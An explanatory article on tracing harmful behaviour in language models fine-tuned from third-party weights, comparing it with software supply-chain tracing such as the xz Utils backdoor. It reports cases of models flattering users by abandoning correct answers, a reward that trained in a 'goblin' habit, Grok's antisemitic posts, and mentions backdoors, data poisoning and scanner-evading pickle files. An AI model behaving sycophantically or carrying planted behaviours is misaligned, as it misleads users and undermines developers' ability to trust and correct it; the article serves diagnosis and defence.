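# Tracing undesirable behaviour in models fine-tuned from third-party pretrained weights

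## What a model takes over from the weights it is fine-tuned from

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers called its weights (or parameters). The code that uses them is short and differs little from one model to the next. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights on large amounts of text until the program produces useful output. Training from scratch is expensive, so many organisations download weights that somebody else has trained and published, train them further on a smaller body of their own text, and use the resulting model. Sometimes that model misbehaves, for example by giving dangerous advice or favouring one group of people over another. The fault may come from the downloaded weights, the new training, a combination of the two, or the software around the model. Telling these causes apart is harder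 than tracing a bug to a component of ordinary software, because software components have names and version numbers.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words produced by a tokenizer. At each position in a text, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer runs the model over a broad collection of text, compares its scores with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. Many repetitions of this produce a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline harmful requests. Most developers therefore add instruction tuning. They train the base model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), and then often on judgements about which of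 two answers is better, or by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that receive a high score.

Fine-tuning is any further training of existing weights on a smaller, more specific dataset, so instruction tuning is itself a kind of fine-tuning. The model that supplies the starting weights is the parent model, whether its developer only pretrained it or instruction-tuned it as well. The model that results is the fine-tuned model. In symbols,

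$$W_{\text{fine-tuned}} = W_{\text{parent}} + \Delta W,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the sum of all the small shifts. The equation makes the problem look easier than it is. $\Delta W$ is exactly what the new training did to the numbers, but the behaviour comes from the sum, after the input has passed through dozens of layers that each work on the results of the layer before. Nobody can run $\Delta W$ alone and watch what it does.

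*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) lists five things that a model inherits through ordinary fine-tuning: the knowledge gained in pretraining, the tokenizer, the associations and opinions that the pretraining text favoured, hidden content, and the licence. Hidden content includes memorised passages and backdoors (planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger). The licence can impose conditions on later developers. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to begin its name with "Llama". Câmara also argues that fine-tuning leaves all of a model's decisive properties unchanged. This argument deserves some caution because he founded a company that builds language models to its own design, a conflict of interest he declares. He is plainly right about the licence and about the tokenizer, since a developer cannot change the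 tokenizer without retraining the layer that reads its tokens. However, later training can shift associations a good deal.

### Adapters, merging, quantization and distillation

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while training an adapter takes fewer resources. The best-known kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the parent's weights and adds a small correction to some of its matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix $W$, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin matrices, $B$ (4,096 × 16) and $A$ (16 × 4,096). The model then computes with $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. Together, $A$ and $B$ hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the number in $W$. The derivative inherits all of the parent's weights unaltered, and anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can remove it to recover the parent.

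Developers often remove that convenience at release by merging the adapter, which means adding $sBA$ to $W$ and publishing the sum as a single set of weights. The published file doesn't separate the parent's weights from the change, so only someone who has the exact parent can recover the change, by subtracting the parent's weights. "Merging" can also mean averaging the weights of several models into one. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) defines such a merged model as having multiple parents. A flaw in it may come from any of them or from the averaging.

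Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model of 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and roughly 4 at 4 bits. The quantized copy inherits everything in coarser form, usually with little loss. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports about 0.1–0.3% relative error each time its procedure expands 4-bit weights, merges an adapter and compresses again. But the changes made by fine-tuning are also small. Where the parent's weights already lie on the coarse grid of values that quantization allows, rounding reverses any change of less than half a grid step. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) cites work on a method named Scale-QLoRA as demonstrating that a naive merge followed by requantization can erase the adaptation. A firm that tests its model before quantizing it therefore tests a different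 model from the one it ships. This is widely relevant because most generative models on Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, rely on adapters, and quantized copies make up a large share of the language models there, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025).

In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, typically smaller model, the student, on them without copying any weights. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) lists distillation among the established ways of reusing a pretrained model. The student takes over whatever the collected outputs show of the teacher's behaviour. Since the student can have its own architecture and tokenizer, comparing the two models' weights may reveal no relation between them.

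### Why developers start from somebody else's weights

The first reason to fine-tune an existing model is that it takes much less computing power than training one from scratch. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, at 1.72 million hours of processor time, and fine-tuning needs only a small part of that. Three of the twelve engineers whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed said that they reuse models because they lack the computing power to do anything else. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) adds that open weights give organisations more freedom to adapt and deploy a model, and let governments tune one on local data under their own law. Hugging Face hosts open models and so has an interest in arguing for them, but developers' behaviour supports its case.

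By its count, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 113,000 derivatives in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, while Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. The totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. In any case, a flaw in one widely used parent could reach a very large number of models, including indirect descendants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 derivatives of a single IBM model over five generations. The model a firm fine-tunes may therefore already have been fine-tuned more than once by others.

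Commercial products are also built this way. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A co-founder acknowledged the omission within days, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor had trained the model extensively. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a large, mostly code-based dataset, followed by reinforcement learning. A Cursor executive told users that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). That figure does not show how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Kimi.

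### Who holds which evidence

An investigator can only run the tests that the available material allows, and the material lies with different parties. (A checkpoint, in the table, is a copy of the weights that the developer saved at some point during training. A model card is the descriptive page that accompanies a published model.)

| Party | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Pretraining and instruction-tuning data, checkpoints, training logs | The fine-tuner's data, often any knowledge that the derivative exists |
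| Model host | Published files, upload dates, licence and parent tags, model cards | Training data and anything unpublished |
| Fine-tuner | Its own data and logs, the parent's weights, the fine-tuned weights | The parent's training data and checkpoints |
| User | Outputs, now and then logits | Weights, data and logs |

There is often an intermediary between the developer and the fine-tuner. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of companies and individuals who quantize, adapt and repackage popular models, so the file a firm downloads may not be the one the original developer published.

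A firm that fine-tunes a model can investigate its behaviour more fully than a user can. With both sets of weights, it can put identical questions to the two models and compare their internals, but it cannot search the parent's training data unless the developer has released it. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A few developers, including the research institute AI2 with its OLMo models, publish both the data and the intermediate stages, so much of the research on where behaviours originate uses OLMo. The host's records can help identify a model's parent, but fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name theirs. Users have less access. "A buyer rarely receives weights," Câmara writes, and the eight tests he proposes for buyers all work through a chat window or a programming interface.

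### Provenance and attribution

Provenance is the full origin and history of a model: its lineage (the chain of models it descends from), its data, its code, and the people and organisations that handled it. Attribution, which is easily confused with provenance, means showing what caused a particular behaviour, such as a training stage, a set of examples or a component inside the network. Knowing where every part of a model came from is not enough to identify which part caused the behaviour.

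OpenAI ran into this with models it had trained itself. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company had the data, checkpoints and logs, and knew where the models came from. It noticed the pattern in November 2025 but found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 some months later, when GPT-5.5 was already in training. This took so long partly because the habit had at first looked harmless. OpenAI traced it to a "Nerdy" personality setting, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In training for that setting, a reward meant to encourage playful language had scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same task in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The habit then appeared without the setting too, and OpenAI thinks the reuse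 of model outputs as training data helped it spread.

It is also possible to trace a behaviour to its cause without knowing anything about the data or ancestry of the model's weights. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced this to a change in code upstream of the chatbot. An outdated instruction had got into the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, and the company blamed that prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Outsiders have only xAI's word for this, but if the explanation is correct, it fully accounts for the behaviour.

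### Where a bad behaviour can come from

The running example, including its figures, is invented. A firm that sells household appliances takes an open-weight, instruction-tuned model of 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on its customer support transcripts. The fine-tuned model gives unsafe advice, such as telling a customer to bypass the safety cut-out on a heater, on 12% of a set of test prompts. The parent model does so on 2% of the same prompts. The firm has both sets of weights and its own transcripts, but none of the parent's training data.

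It is tempting to book 2 points to the parent and 10 to the transcripts. The possible sources do not divide so neatly.

Pretraining may have supplied the content. The parent's pretraining data presumably included forum posts by people who bypass cut-outs, and the 2% shows that the parent can already produce such advice. Tendencies of this kind survive later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the values of reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers, differ systematically by base model family, even among reward models that did about equally well on a standard benchmark. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) argues much the same for cognitive biases.

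The parent's instruction tuning is another possible source of undesirable behaviour, which a firm may overlook because it receives the parent already tuned. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a wrong answer that the user suggests. Across released training stages, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. A parent with this weakness might well agree with a customer who proposes a dangerous repair.

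The new fine-tuning can also introduce undesirable behaviour. If support staff gave bad advice, the model may have learned it. The harm can also be less direct. Câmara cites experiments in which models that learned new facts through fine-tuning invented more falsehoods, roughly in proportion to how much they had learned. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared models that shared a base but were trained differently afterwards, and found that they gave in to pressure on different questions. A model's own checkpoint from late in its training predicted most of the pattern, and the base predicted least. The exception was a group of five models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base, where the base alone predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the pattern (1 would be all of it). How much a model takes over from its base therefore depends on how it is trained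 afterwards.

The parent and the transcripts may also have produced the 12% together, when neither would have done so alone. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found an interaction of this kind in Olmo-3-7B, whose share of biased responses rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had more often introduced a new answer when the bias was shallow. With deep biases, the model tended to keep the answer it had preferred since pretraining, and a repeated pattern in the fine-tuning data reinforced it, so a bias of this kind can't be attributed to a single stage. In the firm's case, the transcripts could even be harmless in themselves. Because they are brisk and obliging, they might weaken the caution that instruction tuning had added, and the model might then give advice it had learned in pretraining.

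Finally, the cause may be outside the weights, as xAI said it was with Grok. Câmara points out that much of the protection users notice in a large assistant comes from filters and classifiers around the model, and that the same base model can behave differently through another service. If the firm tested the parent through a commercial service with such a filter, and its own model on a server without one, the filter would account for part of the gap between 2% and 12%. Examining the weights or the transcripts would not reveal this.

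## How faults are traced in software dependencies, and which steps fail for weights

Most programs consist largely of packages, which are bundles of code that other people wrote and published. Each package that a program needs is one of its dependencies, and developers have a fairly settled routine for finding a faulty one. The appliance firm whose fine-tuned model gives unsafe repair advice can follow the same routine for some faults. For a behaviour that the model learned in training, most of the steps have counterparts, but they provide much less information.

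### Tracing a fault to a package

Suppose the firm's web shop, an ordinary program, starts to crash whenever a customer's surname contains an accent. The developers first find out which packages the shop contains. A manifest lists the packages they chose. A lockfile also lists the packages those depend on, and records each package's exact version and a hash, a short fingerprint of the package file's contents. Changing one character of that file changes the hash, so the developers can check that they are running exactly what the lockfile lists.

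The crash produces a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at that moment, with file names and line numbers. Here the last entry is in a package that formats addresses. If an earlier version of the package worked, the developers compare its source code with the current version using a diff, which shows the lines that changed. If many versions lie between the good one and the bad one, the developers can bisect: they test the version in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the faulty change, and repeat. For $n$ versions this takes about $\log_2 n$ tests, so ten tests are enough for 1,000 versions. Bisection requires that versions be easy to build and test and that the fault appear in every version after the change that introduced it, conditions that software usually meets.

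Reading the source only helps if the program was built from it. If a package has a reproducible build, anyone can check this by compiling the source in the same environment and comparing the result with the published file, which should match bit for bit. If the fault is a security risk, the maintainers or a software vendor publish an advisory that lists the affected versions and an identifier from the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. Tools such as npm audit then flag every project whose lockfile contains one of those versions. The patch may be a single line, and the developers confirm that it works by re-entering the accented surname that triggered the fault.

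### The xz Utils backdoor

The 2024 attack on xz Utils was a hard test of this routine. xz Utils is a set of free tools for compressing data, and nearly 30,000 packages in the Linux distributions Debian and Ubuntu used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). A contributor called Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began helping the project in 2021 and later became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 this person released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the attack. The backdoor altered OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins, so that anyone with a particular private key could run commands on a machine without logging in.

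Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor because logins had become slow. A refused login took 0.8 seconds with the new xz library and 0.3 seconds without it, as Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. A list of OpenSSH's own dependencies would not have led him to xz, because OpenSSH doesn't use it directly. Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH to communicate with systemd, the program that starts services on many Linux machines, and systemd's library depends on the xz library. Freund at first suspected Debian's version of the package and sent his preliminary report to Debian's security team, but the fault was in the original project. A firm makes the same mistake if it blames its own fine-tuning for a flaw in the parent model.

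With no crash to give him a stack trace, Freund recorded the instructions that the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the recordings diverged. This led him to a function that checks login keys, which the backdoor had redirected to its own code. This method worked even though the backdoor stayed inactive if certain debugging settings were present and appeared to detect some debuggers.

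Comparing source code was less useful. Comparing successive versions in the project's public repository would have shown some new binary test files and little to cause alarm. These files contained the backdoor, but the instructions for unpacking them were only in the release archive, which Jia Tan had uploaded separately. Comparing the archive with the repository exposes those instructions, but few people had reason to do so. Distributions often rely on separately uploaded archives. Of roughly 61 important Debian packages that Lins and colleagues checked, only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates from the repository, and for 9 the researchers could not identify where the code had come from.

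The same trick would have defeated bisection. A copy compiled from the repository never unpacks the hidden code, so every version would have passed the test. The hash in a lockfile would have matched, because it only confirms that a file is the one the maintainer published. Lins and colleagues point out that a reproducible build would not have helped either, since compiling the compromised archive again produces the same compromised library. A stricter build process might have worked. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) argues that isolating the build phases from one another would have kept the backdoor out of the library.

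Freund's public message of 29 March 2024 already included a CVE identifier and a script to check whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable. Distributions soon returned to earlier versions, but Liguori (2024), replying to Freund, advised against trusting older archives because the attacker had access to the signing key and could have altered them. GitHub disabled the repository, which broke the links to the evidence in the original report, and Patrakov (2024) reposted them from a mirror. In August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in at least 35 published system images.

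The discovery owed a lot to luck. Testing whether logins worked would have revealed nothing, because they still worked normally for anyone without the attacker's key. Freund noticed a side effect about five weeks after the release. But the investigation then traced it to particular files, and the project's history showed who had added them and when.

### The same steps for weights

The appliance firm also starts with a symptom, since 12% of its model's answers are unsafe, compared with 2% of the parent's. The table shows how each step changes when the dependency is a set of weights.

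| Step in software | Nearest counterpart for weights | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest and lockfile | The parent's name on the model card, with an exact revision | Many cards omit the parent, few projects specify a revision, and neither covers the training data |
| Stack trace | A recording of the activations (the numbers the network computes internally) during an answer | Nearly all the weights contribute to every answer, so the recording does not single out a faulty place |
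| Source diff | The parent's weights subtracted from the fine-tuned weights | No readable source and no local change |
| Bisection over versions | Tests on checkpoints from training | Few developers publish checkpoints, and a behaviour can grow gradually, with no first bad version |
| Reproducible build | A repeat of the training with the same data and settings | No cheap rebuild, usually no access to the parent's data, and often no exact match |
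| Public advisory | A scanner's warning or a note on the model card | No standard identifier or list of affected versions for a learned behaviour |
| Patch | Further training, or direct changes to the weights | No minimal patch: a correction can alter unrelated answers |

Freund's recordings were informative because the two runs diverged at a particular instruction. The parent and the fine-tuned model have no such point of divergence. In an ordinary dense network, which uses all its layers for every token, both models perform the same multiplications in the same order, but with different numbers. This is true whether the answer tells a customer to leave the safety cut-out alone or to bypass it. Nor does the bad answer produce an error message, because the program has run correctly.

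The weight diff is easy to compute but hard to use. Full fine-tuning can change all 8 billion of the firm's weights. An adapter's two thin matrices are small, but their product generally changes every entry of the matrix they correct. A developer reading a source diff can dismiss most of it at a glance, because a new comment or a renamed variable doesn't cause crashes. But when a weight changes from 0.0132 to 0.0129, nobody can tell from those numbers whether the change has anything to do with heaters.

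The firm can bisect its own training to a limited extent. If it saved checkpoints, it can test each one, though it may find that the rate of unsafe answers rose gradually from 2% to 12%. It could also bisect its data by fine-tuning the parent on half of the transcripts, keeping whichever half reproduces the behaviour, and halving again. With 50,000 transcripts, this takes about 16 rounds of training, which may be affordable for a model of this size. But halving only works if a few transcripts are responsible. If the brisk tone of thousands of transcripts weakened the parent's caution, each half will reproduce some of the behaviour, and the search won't converge. The firm can't bisect pretraining because it lacks the data and couldn't afford even one run.

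Reverting to an earlier version also works less well for weights. Users of xz lost very little by returning to an older release. If the firm goes back to the parent, it loses everything it gained from fine-tuning, and the parent still gives unsafe advice on 2% of the prompts.

### What projects record about the models they use

The gap in the table's first row should be the easiest to close, because models can have versions and hashes too. Hugging Face keeps every model in a repository that records its changes, and a developer can request an exact revision. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied how projects manage their models in practice. They took 310 open-source Python projects and compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases, starting from the point where each project first used a pretrained model. A model changed in 14.4% of the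 pairs, while a conventional library changed in 38.1%. The changes themselves were also different:

| | Pretrained models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements by another model or library | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | Not detectable | 38.9% |
| Changes that developers documented | 37.9% | 66.7% (in a sample of 420) |

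The missing figure for version updates matters most for tracing. Updates are the most common kind of library change, but the researchers had no reliable way to detect them in models. Only 15.9% of the 539 models in their data had names that indicated a version, and in an earlier study they cite, only 12% of projects specified a revision. Code that requests a model by name alone normally receives the current contents of the repository, so the model can change while the code stays the same. The 14.4% figure therefore probably understates how often the models in use changed. The method also misses models whose names appear only in configuration files.

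These projects load models but do not necessarily fine-tune them, so the figures may not apply to firms like the one in the example. But the study selected mature projects with regular releases, and less careful projects may well keep worse records. If the appliance firm fine-tuned one revision of the parent and later measured the 2% on another, the comparison would mix the effect of the transcripts with the effect of an unnoticed update.

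The study also recorded developers' reasons for 328 of the model changes. For 107 of these, the reason was inadequate testing or evaluation, and often the developers had added another model to check or benchmark the one they already used. Developers seldom do this with libraries, because they can read a library's code and its output is largely predictable. With models they rely on comparison instead. Most of the investigation that the appliance firm can carry out also relies on comparison.

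### Faults in the file and faults in the learned behaviour

The software routine works much better when the fault is in the model's file than when it is in the weights. Many models are still stored in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. An attacker can also publish a repository under a name that resembles a popular model's, or hide a harmful instruction in a configuration file. Unverified downloads add to the risk. These are ordinary software risks, so scanners can search files for suspicious instructions, and other software can compare names and hashes automatically. However, researchers have built pickle files that evade scanners.

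In the largest study of such files in use, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's public database had flagged as unsafe. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 derivatives. Some of these uses are harmless. For example, the model with the most references is one that Hugging Face provides for automated tests. A name in the code also doesn't prove that anyone loads the file, so the counts measure possible exposure rather than actual attacks.

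To see how the code handled the models, the researchers then extracted recurring patterns from 1,156 Python files. No pattern included a check of a model's origin or integrity before loading. The conditions in the code were used for other purposes, such as choosing which model to load or checking whether a saved copy already existed. This result shows that origin and integrity checks are rare, but some projects may still have them, because a search for recurring patterns would miss a check that only a handful of projects perform. A closer look at the most common frameworks supports this finding. Of 533 places where code loaded a flagged file in a way that could run hidden instructions, 261 omitted or disabled an available safeguard, and the other 272 used functions that did not offer one.

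Conventional packages are better protected than model weights, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Lockfiles contain hashes, and audit tools warn developers about known vulnerabilities in the packages they import. A warning about a flagged model appears only on the model's page at the host, not in the code that loads it. This gap looks fixable with existing techniques, including signatures and bills of materials (machine-readable lists of a product's components).

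However, the study mostly concerns faults in files, and a model with a safe file can still give dangerous advice. The database does not cover data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through its training data. Its backdoor category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, meaning the operations it performs, but not behaviour that the weights acquired in training. For example, one flagged model in the study classifies text as positive or negative. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, four of which had switched to safetensors, a format that stores numbers and no executable code. The switch removes the risk of running hidden instructions but does not change the weights, so the four models keep any biases they inherited. The appliance firm could likewise scan its parent model, find nothing wrong, and still be unable to explain the advice about heaters.

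### Conventional software can be opaque too

This comparison makes tracing software faults look easier than it sometimes is. Many firms run closed programs whose source code they have never seen. Others depend on packages that they did not choose and could not name, and the xz case shows that the purpose of code can be hidden even when its source is open. Reproducible builds are also far from universal. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which 38% of the examined package versions on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, were not reproducible.

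Specialists can still compare two versions of a closed program without the source, though, because the program consists of instructions. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compiled the xz library from version 5.4.7 and from the compromised 5.6.0, and had two language models summarise the differences between the compiled files. GPT-5 identified the update as malicious from its own summaries and from those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini recognised the attack in GPT-5's summaries but judged the update harmless from its own. Because this was a single attack and the researchers knew the answer in advance, the result is weak evidence of how reliable the method would be on an unknown program. But it does show that a compiled file retains enough structure for someone to describe what changed.

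Deep dependency trees are mainly a problem of scale. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 packages for building and running language models and the 28,704 dependency links between them. Critical vulnerabilities reached an average of 142 packages at the second level of the trees and 238 at the third. No developer could track this many by hand, but the affected packages can be counted because packages declare what they depend on. A fine-tuned model has no comparable declaration linking a particular answer to a particular part of the parent model or to the training texts behind it.

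Jia Tan could disguise the backdoor in many ways, but it still had to exist as a sequence of instructions somewhere in the library. Another developer, Florian Weimer, extracted it as a single file, which Freund attached to his message so that others could analyse it. Lins and colleagues consider this a strength of open source because many experts could work on the problem at once, and they expect that similar attacks on closed software exist. In both open and closed software, removing the injected code removes the backdoor and leaves the rest of the software working.

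The unsafe advice about heaters may not come from any specific part of the weights. Nobody wrote the weights that produce it, and the same weights also produce the model's correct answers about heaters, its grammar and its polite tone. Some software faults also lack a single faulty part, because they arise from the interaction of components that each work correctly, and these can take experts months to find. Some behaviours of neural networks, in turn, may turn out to depend on a small part of the network. But a developer tracing a software fault can normally expect to find a specific piece of code to change, and an investigator examining weights can't assume there is an equivalent.

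The weights are easier to observe than the xz backdoor, which checked its surroundings and could stay inactive when someone tried to study it. A network's weights operate only on the tokens in the input, so the firm can repeat a prompt as often as it likes and record every number the model computes without changing its answer. Freund had to work around the backdoor's defences to get a usable recording. The firm can get a complete one with standard tools, but then has to interpret billions of numbers.

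## Why size and architecture hide the cause of a behaviour

Nobody can interpret a model's weights, partly because there are so many of them. Several other obstacles would remain in a much smaller network, and they need different remedies. For example, more computing power helps an investigator search a large network, but it does not reveal how somebody else trained it.

### A small change in every weight

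After full fine-tuning, an investigator might sort the shifts in the appliance firm's 8 billion weights by size and start with the largest, but a shift's effect also depends on the numbers that the weight multiplies. Suppose a neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, has 4,096 inputs, each equal to +1 or −1, and fine-tuning has moved every weight by 0.0003, some up and some down. If the signs of the inputs are unrelated to the signs of the shifts, most of the shifts cancel out, and the neuron's total typically changes by about 0.02 (0.0003 × √4,096). If a prompt produces inputs whose signs all match those of the shifts, the total changes by 1.2, or 64 times as much. The weight changes are identical in both cases, and none stands out by size. A fine-tuned model can therefore behave like its parent on most prompts and quite differently on a few, and the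 investigator cannot identify those few from the sorted list.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network, offers better methods than sorting, but applying them to large networks takes a lot of resources. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the computations behind a behaviour may be spread over many components. Most current methods for tracing these computations explain only why the model chose one particular token. An answer that tells a customer how to bypass a safety cut-out may be 200 tokens long, with perhaps no single token that is harmful on its own.

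### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons in a large network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes the network harder to search. If each neuron had one meaning, an investigator could look for the neuron that responds to safety devices and check how fine-tuning had changed it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models, and uses small artificial networks to study a possible reason, called superposition. A feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "this text is about heaters". In superposition, features overlap, so a layer with 4,096 neurons may represent many more than 4,096 features.

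The smallest useful example has two neurons, A and B, and three features. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart:

$$f_{\text{heaters}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_{\text{refunds}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_{\text{delivery}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The first coordinate is the activation of neuron A and the second is that of neuron B. Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's arrow, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For a text about heaters alone, the activations are (1, 0). The heater reading is 1, and the other two readings are −0.5, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. A common operation, ReLU, removes these false readings by replacing negative numbers with zero. This works well when only one topic comes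 up. For a text about both heaters and refunds, the two arrows add up to about (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three topics come up, the arrows cancel out and every reading is zero.

Suppose the investigator blames neuron A for the advice about heaters and sets its activation to zero. The table shows how strongly each topic then registers when it is the only topic in the text. It also shows the effect of disabling neuron B instead.

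| Topic of the text | Both neurons working | Neuron A disabled | Neuron B disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refunds | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Delivery dates | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Disabling neuron A removes the heater feature but also weakens the other two by a quarter. Disabling neuron B leaves the heater feature unchanged but makes texts about refunds and texts about delivery dates produce the same activations, (−0.5, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them. Changing a weight that feeds one of these neurons has similar side effects. In a real layer, each feature may involve hundreds of neurons, each of which may also be involved in many other features.

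Superposition is practical because most features are inactive most of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that most possible collisions between features therefore never happen, and that rare features are well suited to sharing space. In one experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network with two dimensions for five features represented only the two most important when the features were active most of the time. Bypassing a heater's cut-out is presumably a rare topic in the parent's training text, so any feature for it is likely to overlap with others.

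Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Whatever makes a neuron polysemantic, an investigator who disables it should expect side effects.

The architecture of language models also makes the cause of a behaviour harder to find. In a transformer, the design behind most of them, each layer adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. According to the survey, nothing in the stream favours one axis over another. A developer could rotate the stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves the same but has different values for a large share of its weights. A single coordinate of the stream therefore need not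 mean anything on its own.

### Updates that depend on earlier updates

Each small step of training starts from the result of all the steps before it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t, x_t).$$

$w_t$ is the current set of weights, $x_t$ is the current training example and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $g$ points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so the step goes in the opposite direction. The gradient depends on the current weights as well as the example, so the same example can affect different parent models differently.

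A model with two weights can show this. Its output is the product of $a$ and $b$. One parent has $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, another has $a = 4$ and $b = 0.25$, and both output 1. Each then receives one training step on an example whose correct answer is 2, with a step size of 0.1 and an error equal to half the squared difference from 2. The first parent's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, and its output rises to 1.21. The second parent's weights become 4.025 and 0.65, and its output rises to 2.62. No test of the outputs could have distinguished the two parents before the step. Because the example's effect depends on the parent, it makes little sense to ask how much of the result is due to the example alone.

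Machine learning engineers call this problem entanglement. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), a paper from Google, summarises it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a model changes, for example, training may give all the other inputs a different importance. The paper covers a system's input signals, settings and choice of data, not successive updates to weights, but the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, where everything the model learned earlier affects what it learns next.

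Sculley and colleagues also warn against correction cascades, in which a team takes a model built for one problem and trains a second model to correct its output for a slightly different problem. The second model depends on the first, so improving the first can make the combination worse. An adapter is also a correction to one particular model. If the parent's developer published a version with better safety training, the appliance firm could not assume that its old adapter would work with the new weights. Combining the two might even bring the unsafe advice back.

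### Models that pass the same tests

Models from different training runs can also get equal test scores and still behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) address this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It is called underspecification because the training data and the test leave part of the model's behaviour undetermined. The two parents in the example above differ in this way, giving the same output until further training reveals the difference.

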